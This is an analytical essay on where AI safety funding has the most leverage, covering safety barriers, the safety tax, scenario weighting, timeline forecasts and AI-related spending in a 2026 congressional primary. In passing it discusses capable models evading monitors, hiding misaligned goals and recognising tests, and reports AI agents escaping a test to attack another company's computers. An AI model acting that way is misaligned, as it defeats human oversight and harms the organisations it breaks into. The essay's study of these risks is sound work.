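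If a manager asked the staff which task worried them most, they would probably name the tool. That worry would be justified if the tool might take twenty months. An uncertain task becomes a bottleneck when it could finish after the rest of the project, so the length of the other chain of tasks matters as much as the spread of the estimate.

Now suppose the developer shortens the test and evaluation to six months in total. If the tool is equally likely to take any length of time from two to eight months, it has a one in three chance of causing the delay. Cutting three months from the test and evaluation brings the release forward by only 2.7 months on average, and cutting a fourth would save less time than any of the first three. At five months, the tool is as likely to hold up the release as the test and evaluation are. As evaluations get faster, the tool is more likely to become the bottleneck,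 so a funder who keeps paying to speed them up will get less and less for the money.

### Bottlenecks move

AI may be making scientific ideas so easy to produce that testing and checking them becomes the bottleneck. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, treats validating AI-generated ideas as the biggest new question for policymakers and science funders.

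For example, a laboratory that has 20 ideas a month and can test 10 adds 10 to its backlog each month. If AI doubles the number of ideas, the laboratory still tests 10, and the backlog grows by 30 a month. If AI also doubles the number of tests, the backlog grows by 20 a month, which is still twice as fast as before.

Checking ideas may be a bigger bottleneck in safety research than in most fields. An alignment method that works on today's models may fail on stronger ones, and nobody can safely test it on a system that would be catastrophic if the method failed. If AI soon proposes thousands of alignment ideas, extra funding may do more good if it goes to ways of checking them rather than to producing more.

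### When limited capability stops being the safeguard

A large shift of this kind may be close at the leading developers. In its August 2026 report on its own models, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published an outside review of that argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low as their best guess, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

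Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, and that monitoring and other measures would probably limit the harm if such misalignment existed anyway. This layered argument resembles the system in which any one barrier is enough to prevent a catastrophe. In an invented example, the probability of preventing a catastrophe is 0.98 for limited capability, 0.9 for alignment and 0.7 for safeguards. If the barriers are independent, all three fail with probability 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.0006.

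| Chance that limited capability prevents a catastrophe | Risk of catastrophe | Pivot probability of alignment | Pivot probability of safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.06% | 0.006 | 0.002 |
| 0.20 | 2.4% | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 0 | 3% | 0.30 | 0.10 |

When the first barrier drops from 0.98 to 0.20, alignment and safeguards become forty times as pivotal, although neither has changed. Anyone who looked only at the top row would think that better monitoring was hardly worth funding.

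The real change could be worse, because the barriers are not independent. A model capable enough to cause a catastrophe would also be better at evading monitors and hiding misaligned goals from its testers. If the chance of each barrier preventing a catastrophe fell at the same time, to 0.8 for alignment, 0.4 for safeguards and 0.20 for capability, the risk would be 9.6%, or 160 times the original. Anthropic says its own argument is limited because capabilities and dangerous tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, and because models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

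It is also doubtful that anyone would notice the change in time. Jurkovic and colleagues were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, and examples that Anthropic withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside. Their review was fairly lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

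METR had much more access for two further documents in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again finds that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but also that they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so outsiders have to take part of the conclusion on trust.

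METR estimates that Anthropic's capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). AI itself probably accounts for most of the increase, and METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. Mowshowitz adds that a naive extrapolation would put full self-improvement less than a year away. The range is wide, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible readings. But even the middle estimate would halve the time left before AI's limited capabilities no longer protect people. Effective monitoring and trustworthy alignment tests take time to build, so a funder should value them by their pivot probability at completion.

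### Where the safety tax peaks

The safety tax is the extra money, staff, computing or time needed to build an AI system safely, beyond the minimum needed to build an equally capable one. Danger arises when developers are unwilling or unable to commit these extra resources, so it matters at which stage of development the tax is highest.

AI can change the safety tax by speeding up capability research and safety research by different amounts. Suppose safe development requires one unit of safety progress for every four units of capability progress, and each unit of either at first takes one unit of effort. Safety work then adds 25% to the effort spent on capabilities, a tax of 25%. If AI makes capability research ten times as productive and safety research only twice as productive, four units of capability progress take 0.4 units of effort and one unit of safety progress takes 0.5. The tax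 rises to 125%, even though safety progress now takes less effort than before. If the gains were reversed, the tax would fall to 5%.

The required safety tax plausibly peaks when AI is somewhat more intelligent than people, and is lower before and after. Systems about as intelligent as humans have few ways to cause an existential catastrophe. They would struggle to build up power of their own or run a large enough secret laboratory, and a system hiding inside an AI company would have to evade people who control the hardware and are looking for it. Much later, researchers and AI systems may have a good theory of alignment and know how to build minds that think safely without much supervision.

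In between, the systems are powerful enough to be very dangerous while the methods are still immature. Capability research is also most likely to outpace safety research in this period. AI may have mastered only some fields by then, and capability research is likely to be among the first because its results are easier to score. Before this period, people do much of the work in both, so neither can get too far ahead. With strong superintelligence, AI could probably do both well, and the balance would depend on how people divided the computing power.

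I find the argument for the tax's rise more convincing than the argument for its fall. The tax falls only if the systems that work out the theory of alignment are trustworthy and good at questions whose answers nobody can check by experiment. AI has so far improved fastest where answers are clearly right or wrong, so it may stay weak at such questions for longer than this picture assumes. The tax may also be higher in the early period than the picture suggests. OpenAI's agents came nowhere near establishing an independent power base when they attacked Hugging Face, but the attack shows that AI systems can get out of a test and into another company's computers.

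It is uncertain whether developers will accept the tax at its peak. The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic because the third version of its safety policy dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show that the risk was acceptable. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility and, as Mowshowitz reports, listed sacrifices the company has made, such as delaying its Mythos model and filtering biology-related requests very aggressively. Those sacrifices show that a leading company will accept some tax, but they amounted to much less than 125%.

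Time may be the hardest requirement of safe development to meet. Suppose safe development at the peak takes five extra months and the leader is two months ahead of its nearest rival. The leader can delay by two months without losing its place. To cover the other three, it needs its rival to slow down too, a government to make both wait, or AI to speed up the safety research. If the leader skips those three months instead, it will build the most dangerous systems without three months of the safety work they need.

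Agreements of this kind take longer to negotiate than the delay they would provide, so the political work has to start before the peak. Training AI to do safety research also has to start before then. Current systems need attention too, because they belong to the first stage with a serious risk, and a catastrophe at that stage would leave no later stage to prepare for.

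## Whether to work for the futures that hang in the balance

Nobody knows how high the safety tax will peak or how soon, so funders have to prepare for several scenarios. Common advice is to work for the scenarios in which success and failure are both likely, and to spend little on those in which the outcome is nearly settled, just as a vote counts most in a close election. Similar advice, to work on the most uncertain law, failed in the three-point example, but for whole scenarios it is sometimes right.

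### The argument and its history

The argument starts from the premise that AI could develop in several ways and that a funder can't choose which one happens. In some scenarios safety is so easy that things go well without the funder's help, and in others it is so hard that the funder's help won't prevent a disaster. Effort therefore changes the outcome most in the scenarios in between. If success is worth the same in every scenario, and people can aim their work at particular scenarios, they should aim at the ones in between, unless those are very unlikely.

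Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, used a version of this reasoning in 2017. *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* is a fictional dialogue about a company that builds trading drones and gives no thought to security. The odds against the project are a million to one. Good advice might improve them to 200,000 to one, which adds only four in a million to the chance of success. The same fivefold improvement in the odds would raise a project's chance of success from 15% to 47%.

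By 2022 Yudkowsky thought humanity's chance of survival was close to zero, and he proposed measuring progress by the log-odds of survival, which are the natural logarithm of the odds (the chance of survival divided by the chance of failure). On this measure, each doubling of the odds counts as the same amount of progress, however small the odds are. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply, accepts this aim for the sake of argument but criticizes his slogan, "dying with dignity", as demotivating.

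Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divides the possibilities by how hard it is to make advanced AI safe. In optimistic scenarios, existing training techniques are largely sufficient. In intermediate ones, a catastrophe is plausible but a large scientific effort can prevent it. In pessimistic ones, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, so nobody should build one. Anthropic expected safety research to matter most in the intermediate scenarios, though it gave no probabilities. It also planned for the pessimistic scenarios, in which it would collect evidence that safety techniques don't work and warn the world. It cautioned that a pessimistic scenario might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist.

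*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts scenarios by how much effort companies and governments put into safety. Greenblatt estimates that the risk of an AI takeover ranges from 7% with the most effort to 75% with almost none, and recommends working mainly on the scenarios in between.

### When the closest scenario matters most

Suppose a given amount of effort raises the log-odds of success by the same amount in every scenario. If p is the chance of success and L is its log-odds, then

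p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−L))

and the slope of this S-shaped logistic curve is

dp/dL = p(1 − p)

The gain from a small shift is therefore largest when p is 0.5. Since p(1 − p) is also the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, the gain is largest in the most uncertain scenario. The federal law in the three-point example was uncertain too, but it rarely decided the overall outcome. Here the overall outcome itself is uncertain, so we don't need to ask whether it is pivotal.

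For example, suppose safety is easy, intermediate or hard, with the invented probabilities below, and some effort raises the log-odds by 0.1 in each case.

| Scenario | Probability | Chance of success | Gain if the scenario is real | Gain weighted by probability | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.48 points | 0.24 points | 22% |
| Intermediate | 0.3 | 0.50 | 2.5 points | 0.75 points | 69% |
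| Hard | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.48 points | 0.10 points | 9% |

The intermediate scenario supplies about 69% of the gain, although it is only 30% likely. Effort has about five times as much leverage there as in the easy scenario, so the intermediate scenario is the better target unless it is less than a fifth as likely as the easy one.

The effort in the table helps in all three scenarios and gains 1.08 points in total. A project that helps only in the intermediate scenario would have to raise the log-odds there by more than 0.144 to gain more than that. So it doesn't follow that 69% of a budget should go to such projects.

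Unlike uncertainty within a scenario, uncertainty about which scenario is real doesn't make effort more effective. The overall chance of success in the example is 0.635. Someone who treated the example as a single contest with that chance would expect a gain of about 2.3 points, more than twice the true figure. The estimate is too high because only 0.108 of the overall variance of 0.232 comes from uncertainty within the scenarios. The other 0.124 comes from not knowing which scenario is real.

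The intermediate scenario could have the same problem. If it is an even mixture of easy and hard cases that nobody can tell apart, its chance of success is still 0.5, but the gain from effort falls from 2.5 points to 0.48. A forecaster who gives humanity a 50% chance may think the contest is close, or may not know whether it is already won or lost. The 50% makes effort more valuable only if the contest is close.

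Averaging log-odds across scenarios can also mislead. Suppose one project raises the log-odds of a good outcome by 0.5 in the hard scenario and another raises them by 0.2 in the intermediate one. Weighted by probability, the average rise is 0.10 for the first project and 0.06 for the second. But the first adds 0.6 percentage points to the overall chance of a good outcome, and the second adds 1.5. Yudkowsky's measure is reliable for someone who is sure which scenario is real, because whatever raises the log-odds in that scenario also raises the chance of success.

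### When effort works differently

A fixed shift in the log-odds of success is only one possible effect of the work. A new research team might have a 2% chance of solving the whole problem independently of everyone else, which would remove 2% of the chance of failure. Or success might require several things to go right, and the work might make one of them 2% more likely than it was, which would make overall success 2% more likely too.

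| Effect of the work | Share of gain from easy | From intermediate | From hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises the log-odds by 0.1 | 22% | 69% | 9% |
| Removes 2% of the chance of failure | 7% | 41% | 52% |
| Multiplies the chance of success by 1.02 | 75% | 24% | 2% |

An independent attempt at a solution raises the chance of success most in the hard scenario, where failure is most common. That result is fragile, because a new team would probably have much less than a 2% chance of solving a problem that defeats almost everyone else. Removing one of several obstacles helps most in the easy scenario, because the other obstacles are already likely to be overcome.

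How much other people spend can matter more than how close the chance of success is to 50%. When a problem's difficulty is unknown, an extra dollar raises the chance of success most where others have spent least. Suppose people will have spent $3 billion on safety if advanced AI arrives early and $30 billion if it arrives late, and the amount needed for success is equally likely to fall in any tenfold range between $100 million and $1 trillion. The chance of success is then 37% in the early case and 62% in the late one, about equally close to 50%. But an extra $10 million adds 0.036 percentage points in the early case and only 0.0036 in the late one. The early case is therefore the better target unless it is less than a tenth as likely as the late one.

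Which scenarios hang in the balance also depends on the kind of work. In Anthropic's pessimistic scenario, research can't make powerful AI safe, but whether governments will stop companies from building it may still be uncertain. Someone campaigning for a pause could have a lot of influence over the outcome in a scenario where an alignment researcher has almost none.

Some efforts change which scenario comes about. In the three-scenario example, moving one percentage point of probability from hard to intermediate adds 0.45 points to the chance of a good outcome, so moving 2.4 points does as much good as raising the log-odds by 0.1 in every scenario. This is impossible if the scenarios describe how hard alignment actually is. Greenblatt's scenarios depend on political will, which people can change, and in the worst of them the main task is to increase it.

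The argument is easiest to misuse when a plan depends on several unlikely conditions. Suppose a research plan helps only if alignment is moderately hard, companies adopt the results, and there are at least five years left. If each condition has an independent 30% chance of holding, the chance that all three hold is 2.7%. Even if the plan gains 2.5 points in that case, it gains only 0.07 points on average, less than a third of what the effort in the table gains from the easy scenario alone. Assuming that a useful scenario is real can be a good way to plan, as long as the calculation still includes the scenario's probability.

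### Forethought's three dates

Success may also be worth more in one scenario than in another. Mia Taylor and William MacAskill make this point in *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, a Forethought research note from January 2026. They compare three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research and development.

| | End of 2027 | End of 2035 | End of 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely leader | A current leading US company | Probably the US, possibly China | The US or China, about equally likely |
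| Progress after automation | Very fast, mainly through better software | Probably slower | Probably slowest |
| The world by then | Much like today | A decade of experience with current AI | AI deeply integrated into the economy |
| Safety community | Rich, but short of time to spend its money | Larger and better prepared | Twenty more years of learning, but perhaps less influence |

Taylor and MacAskill distinguish two ways of improving the long-term future. Takeover impact comes from making an AI takeover less likely. Trajectory impact comes from making the future better if no takeover happens, for example by preventing a small group from using AI to seize power.

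takeover impact = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without a takeover

trajectory impact = increase in that value × chance of avoiding a takeover

Forethought's *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* sets the value of the future at 0 after a takeover and at 1 for the best achievable future. In an invented example, the chance of avoiding a takeover is 0.8 and the value of the future without one is 0.25. Reducing the risk of takeover by one percentage point then adds 0.0025 to the expected value of the future, while raising the value of the future without a takeover by 0.01 adds 0.008. If both changes are equally difficult, work on improving the future without a takeover does more good in this example.

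Each author estimated the value of the future without a takeover by multiplying four probabilities. Extreme concentration of power means that fewer than 20 people control almost all the world's resources.

| Taylor's estimate / MacAskill's estimate | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes, such as pandemics | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
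| Power goes to people with good enough values | 57% / 16.0% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| They reflect well and reach good bargains | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
| Value of the future without a takeover | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.16 / 0.043 |

Much of the pattern depends on which country gains a decisive advantage over all others. For 2027, Taylor gives the United States an 85% chance of doing so and China a 10% chance. The risk that a small group then seizes power is 22% in the United States and about 50% in China, which makes the total risk of extreme concentration of power 24%. By 2045, the American risk falls to 7% because progress is slower and institutions are better prepared, but China's chance of a decisive advantage rises to 50%.

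The future is therefore worth most in the 2035 case. It is worth 29% more than in the 2027 case by Taylor's estimates and 54% more by MacAskill's. Compared with the 2045 case, it is worth 58% more by MacAskill's estimates and, once corrected, about 75% more by Taylor's. The note gives 93% for Taylor, but that figure uses a 2045 value of 0.14, and her four estimates multiply to 0.157.

MacAskill's estimates are about a quarter of Taylor's or less, mainly because he thinks far fewer people have good enough values. This hardly affects the choice between dates, which depends only on how each author's own estimates compare with one another. The ranking is still fragile. Taylor and MacAskill write that they could easily have ranked the 2027 case first if they had made the estimates on a different day, and they consider the method more important than the numbers.

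### Why workers and funders get different answers

On these estimates, people working against a takeover should focus on the 2027 case if they can reduce the risk there by 30–50% more than in the 2035 case. For instance, someone who could reduce the risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 case would need to reduce it by about 1.5 points in the 2027 case. Forethought finds this plausible for experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately. There would be little time to train others, and fewer people would be working on the problem by then.

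For funders, by contrast, Forethought advises aiming closer to 2035. Tens of billions of dollars are hard to spend well in two years, because new organisations need time to grow. Slower progress might also leave a long period in which funders can pay for research by AI systems that people can still control.

The note also treats growth as a reason to favour later dates, since the effective altruism community has historically grown by 10–25% a year. Over eight years, that would multiply its resources by between two and six. But if returns are logarithmic, a donation's effect depends on its size as a share of the field's total resources, so a donor whose money grows sixfold gains nothing by waiting if the whole field also grows sixfold.

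For trajectory work, Forethought tentatively recommends aiming at 2045. It expects a better chance of avoiding a takeover at later dates, because there will be more knowledge, more safety work and slower progress after automation. It is unsure whether people could do more to improve the future by then. They would understand the problems better, but they might have little influence over a government project or a Chinese company.

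So far this has covered only leverage, which is the gain if a given date is the real one. To choose between dates, people also have to multiply that gain by how likely each date is, and the evidence on those likelihoods changed a great deal during 2026.

### How good the timeline forecasts have been

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, Todd expected AI to reach 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it reached 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium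 Prize problems was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

Forecasters underestimated only some things. Todd correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now, and may prove too optimistic about AI revenue. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined a different survey, whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%. The result was 40.7%. Forecasts for two other benchmarks were fairly close, but the forecast for a cybersecurity benchmark was 20 points too low. Shortening every forecast by a fixed amount would therefore be too simple.

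Benchmarks are also weak evidence of how soon AI will automate AI research, which is what Forethought's dates describe. The AI Futures Project forecasts this more directly. In its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, AI automates coding and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised this to 75%. At 65%, the move from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, before allowing for other changes in the speed of progress.

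*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported in April that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported in August that the group's timelines were only slightly shorter.

The large change came in November, after METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even their most aggressive model had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November. Unless companies or governments deliberately slow down, all of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Most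 of their simpler methods point to dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) also concludes from METR's report that Anthropic has probably crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not see the unredacted report.

METR's estimate is the most direct evidence available, but it covers only one company, and outsiders can't see most of what it is based on. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warn that their modelling may contain errors. In an interview from around August, summarised by Robert Wiblin, Toby Ord gave a later median date, 2038, for AI that could take over the world and at least double the speed of scientific progress, though he could not rule out its arrival within nine months.

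### What the new evidence does to the weights

The 2027 case clearly deserves more weight than it did in January. Suppose a reader then gave the 2027, 2035 and 2045 cases probabilities of 15%, 45% and 40%, and now gives them 50%, 30% and 20%. Lifland and colleagues would put more on 2027, and Ord's median suggests much less. Suppose a direct worker can reduce takeover risk by 1.5, 1 and 0.6 units in the three cases, and a funder by 0.6, 1 and 0.8. Combining these invented figures with Taylor's values gives each date's share of the expected gain.

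| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct worker, January weights | 23% | 59% | 18% |
| Direct worker, new weights | 61% | 31% | 7% |
| Funder, January weights | 10% | 64% | 26% |
| Funder, new weights | 37% | 48% | 15% |

The direct worker now gains most from work aimed at 2027, but the funder still gains most from work aimed at 2035 and would switch only if the 2027 case became more than about twice as likely as the 2035 case.

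But leverage in the 2027 case has fallen since January because less time is left. Forethought recommended takeover work for timelines of two to ten years, and the end of 2027 is now about 13 months away, compared with 23 when the note appeared. If a researcher's effect is proportional to the months worked, an experienced researcher starting now can achieve 57% as much by that date as one who started in January. For that researcher, the 2027 case is still slightly ahead of the 2035 case. A recruit who needs six months of training has about seven useful months left, compared with 17 in January, so for them the 2035 case is ahead again, even with the new weights.

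Slow projects lose value but may still be worthwhile. Ord argues for hedging against an early arrival, but also for building institutions, movements and treaties that may take many years. In the example, the chance that a five-year project finishes before AI has automated AI research, after which it would be useless, falls from 85% to 50%. The project is still the better choice if finishing it in time would do more than twice as much good as a quick project that succeeds in every case.

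The argument for aiming trajectory work at 2045 is now weaker, because it depends mostly on the better chance of avoiding a takeover. If that chance is 0.6 in the 2027 case and 0.85 in the 2045 case, the same improvement to the future is worth 1.4 times as much in the 2045 case. Under January's weights, the 2045 case was also 2.7 times as likely as the 2027 case, but under the new weights the 2027 case is 2.5 times as likely as the 2045 case. Aiming at 2045 could still be better if the extra time let people improve the future much more.

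The dates can change. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, which would make 2027 less likely and later years more likely. If the chance of avoiding a takeover is 0.6 in 2027 and 0.75 in 2035, the expected future is worth 0.126 in the 2027 case and about 0.20 in the 2035 case, using Taylor's values. Moving 1.4 percentage points of probability from 2027 to 2035 would do as much good as reducing takeover risk in the 2027 case by one percentage point.

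That comparison overstates the benefit of a pause. Forethought expects slower progress after automation if automation comes later, partly because taking until 2035 to automate AI research would be a sign that AI is hard to improve, and later progress would then probably be slow too. A pause doesn't make AI harder to improve, so progress after a pause could be as fast as it would have been in 2027. A pause can provide time for safety research, treaties and preparing institutions, and its value depends on whether people use the time for them.

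## AI money in the 2026 US elections as a test

A congressional primary in Manhattan in June 2026 allows a rare comparison between an estimate of leverage and a result. Few people publish such estimates in advance, and most AI decisions produce no clear outcome to check them against. Eight months before the vote, Eric Neyman, who had also estimated the value of a Pennsylvania vote in 2024, published a calculation of what a donation to one candidate would achieve. Two rival networks of AI donors then spent more than $21 million on the race.

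The candidate was Alex Bores, the state legislator who sponsored New York's RAISE Act and hoped to pass similar laws in Congress. New York's 12th district is so Democratic that the winner of the party's primary was practically certain to win in November, so Neyman considered only the primary.

### From $85,000 to one percentage point

When Bores entered the race in October 2025, Neyman gave him a 20% chance of winning. A little more money can change the result only if Bores would otherwise lose narrowly, so Neyman's calculation directly uses the probability that Bores would lose by fewer than 1,000 votes, not his overall chance of winning.

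A rough version of the estimate assumes that the gap between the top two candidates is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 30 percentage points, so there is a 1 in 30 chance that it is under one point. Bores had about a two in three chance of being in the top two and, in a race that close, an even chance of losing. Multiplying these three probabilities gives 1 in 90, or about 1.1%. Neyman also simulated the candidates' vote shares, which raised the estimate to 1.45%. With 90,000 voters, 1,000 votes are slightly more than one point, so the final figure was 1.6%.

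The other main input was the cost of gaining one more vote. Neyman usually assumes $100 for a primary campaign, but tripled this because advertising in New York is expensive and Bores would already have plenty of money. At $300 each, 1,000 votes would cost $300,000. Neyman then adjusted the estimate in two ways.

| Step | Cost of raising Bores's chance by one point |
|---|---|
| $300,000 buys 1.6 points | about $190,000 |
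| Launch-day money counts 2.5 times, because early strength attracts endorsements | about $75,000 |
| The opponents' response cancels a tenth of the effect | about $85,000 |

Money given later in 2025 counted only twice, which made a point cost about $105,000.

Before these adjustments, one extra vote had about a 1 in 62,500 chance of deciding the primary. Ord's lower bound for a two-candidate race with the same turnout and underdog is 1 in 225,000, so Neyman's figure is about 3.6 times the minimum, which is not excessive.

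### What one seat would be worth

A separate estimate covered the effect of a Bores victory on existential risk, which includes human extinction and other permanent disasters. Neyman thought this risk would be 5 percentage points lower if the US government generally made wise decisions about AI than if it made unwise ones. Congress accounts for perhaps 10% of the importance of those decisions, and Bores might make Congress 2% better. Neyman doubled the result because about half of Bores's influence might come outside Congress, for instance in a cabinet post:

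5% × 10% × 2% × 2 = 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000

Together, the two estimates imply that $85,000 on launch day would reduce existential risk by 1 in 500,000.

The 2% serves as a pivot probability here. If all 535 members of Congress mattered equally, each would account for about 0.2%, so Neyman was assuming that Bores would matter ten times as much as an average member, because he might be the only one to put AI safety first. Such a member could write bills, correct other people's, and get money for safety research into the budget, none of which depends on casting the deciding vote. The assumption is plausible, but that degree of influence is much harder to estimate than the chance of a close primary.

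Neyman also considered what else the money could do. At $85,000 a point, a whole seat is worth about $8.5 million, which might instead start ten people on careers in AI governance. Neyman judged that Bores in Congress would probably do substantially more good. The $8.5 million is an estimate of the seat's value, and spending that much would not necessarily have guaranteed a win, because later votes cost a campaign more than the first ones.

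### Checking the model before the vote

In *Epistemic Spot Check*, Michael Dickens (2025) rebuilt the first half of the calculation in Squiggle, a programming language for calculating with ranges. Dickens thought the calculation's structure was very reasonable but was less sure of its answer. Dickens inferred from Neyman's figures a 50% chance that, for money given after launch day, a point cost between $49,000 and $210,000. The rebuilt model gave a wider 50% range of $36,000 to $380,000.

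Most of that spread comes from uncertainty about how much it costs to win a vote. In fifteen minutes of searching, Dickens found an estimate of $145 from elections in the 1990s and a campaign mail experiment that implied an implausibly low cost. Neyman's $300 still seemed about right, but Dickens put a tenfold difference between the 25th and 75th percentiles. Another five to ten hours of reading might have narrowed that range, which would have been little work for anyone about to spend millions on the race.

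Dickens postponed the second half of the calculation, so nobody checked the weaker part. If the 5%, the 10% and the 2% are each typically wrong by a factor of three, and the errors are independent, their product is typically wrong by a factor of nearly seven. Neyman had also picked this donation as one of the best opportunities ever, so it is subject to the optimizer's curse, the tendency to overestimate options chosen because they look best.

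### A closer race, a less useful dollar

Neyman revised the estimate in April 2026, two months before the vote, in *Update on the Alex Bores campaign*. Bores's chances had improved, and a narrow loss was about one and a half times as likely as before. But Bores had raised more than Neyman expected and outside groups were spending far more, so each extra dollar would win fewer votes. Donations also no longer had the extra value of arriving early.

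| | Launch day, October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that Bores wins | 20% | 30% |
| Chance of losing by fewer than 1,000 votes | 1.6% | about 2.4% |
| Votes gained by spending $3,500 | about 12 | about 5 |
| Increase in the chance of winning from $3,500 | 0.04 points | just over 0.01 points |

A donor looking for the most uncertain contest would have preferred April, because 30% is closer to 50% than 20% is. But Neyman estimated that the same donation did less than a third as much in April.

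Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes strict AI rules, had spent about $2.5 million on advertisements attacking Bores. Neyman thought the attacks accounted for part of the improvement in Bores's chances, because they had led to favourable national news stories about him. The October model had included a 10% penalty for the opponents' response, but in this case the response may have helped.

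### What a gap of 4,303 votes can tell us

On 23 June, Micah Lasher won the primary by 4,303 votes, with 41,940 to Bores's 37,637 in the certified count. At the April rate of $700 a vote, closing that gap would have cost about $3 million. Donors may give a candidate at most $3,500 for a primary, so Bores's campaign would have needed about 860 more donors giving the maximum.

The true cost was probably higher. City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* puts outside spending in support of Bores at around $18 million. At $700 a vote, that money would have bought him 25,700 votes, more than two-thirds of the votes he received. Each vote more likely cost much more than $700, in which case another $3 million from the same groups would have fallen well short. Neyman had guessed that a dollar spent by an outside group does about a quarter as much as a dollar donated early to the campaign itself.

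Bores's loss does little to discredit Neyman's forecast, because a candidate with a 20% chance loses four times out of five. If another forecaster had given Bores only a 5% chance, the loss would have been just 1.19 times as likely under that forecast as under Neyman's, so it should hardly change anyone's view of which was better.

Neyman's 1.6% estimate for the chance of a loss by fewer than 1,000 votes is even harder to test. If the true chance had been ten times lower, the actual result would have been only 1.5% more likely. Telling the two figures apart would take hundreds of similar races. In 300 races, we would expect about five such losses if Neyman's figure is right, and at most one if the lower figure is.

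A single race can still inform some of the inputs. The vote shares imply a turnout of about 107,500, a fifth more than Neyman assumed. The gap was 4 percentage points, and the rough October version put the chance of a gap that small at only 13%. A forecaster who had expected anything from 0 to 10 points would have given the actual gap three times the probability, so the result supports Neyman's later view that the race was closer than it first looked.

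Neyman had expected Leading the Future to spend about $2 million if it entered the race, but it spent over $8 million. Donors need to know how much of that spending was a reaction to donations, and they can't tell from the total. They also can't tell how much each additional vote cost, because nobody knows how many votes Bores would have received with less money. Finding out would take an experiment, such as leaving some randomly chosen neighbourhoods without advertisements.

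The most expensive fight over AI in the election was between two candidates who both wanted AI to be safer. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Lasher, like Bores, campaigned on AI safety. The value of a Bores victory was therefore the difference between him and Lasher, which is smaller than if Lasher had been indifferent to the subject. If Lasher improves Congress half as much as Bores would have, the gain from electing Bores falls from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 10,000.

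### Two networks and $79 million

Both networks in the New York race use super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited amounts on an election if they don't coordinate with a candidate. Citation Needed's *Networks*, part of independent researcher Molly White's spending tracker, describes both networks. Leading the Future wants one federal framework that overrides stricter state laws. Its money comes mainly from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. Public First formed in response and says it wants stronger safeguards. Each network has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans.

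The tracker lists Anthropic as Public First's main funder. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Anthropic also gave millions to an affiliated nonprofit on condition that the money not go to elections, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million himself.

| Spending by July 2026 | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| For Democrats | $7.2 million | $15.6 million |
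| For Republicans | $9.3 million | $4.7 million |
| Against Democrats | $8.0 million | none |
| Against Republicans | none | $0.1 million |

Leading the Future spent about a third of its money opposing Bores in the New York primary. Public First spent around $15 million supporting him, about 70% of everything it had spent by then.

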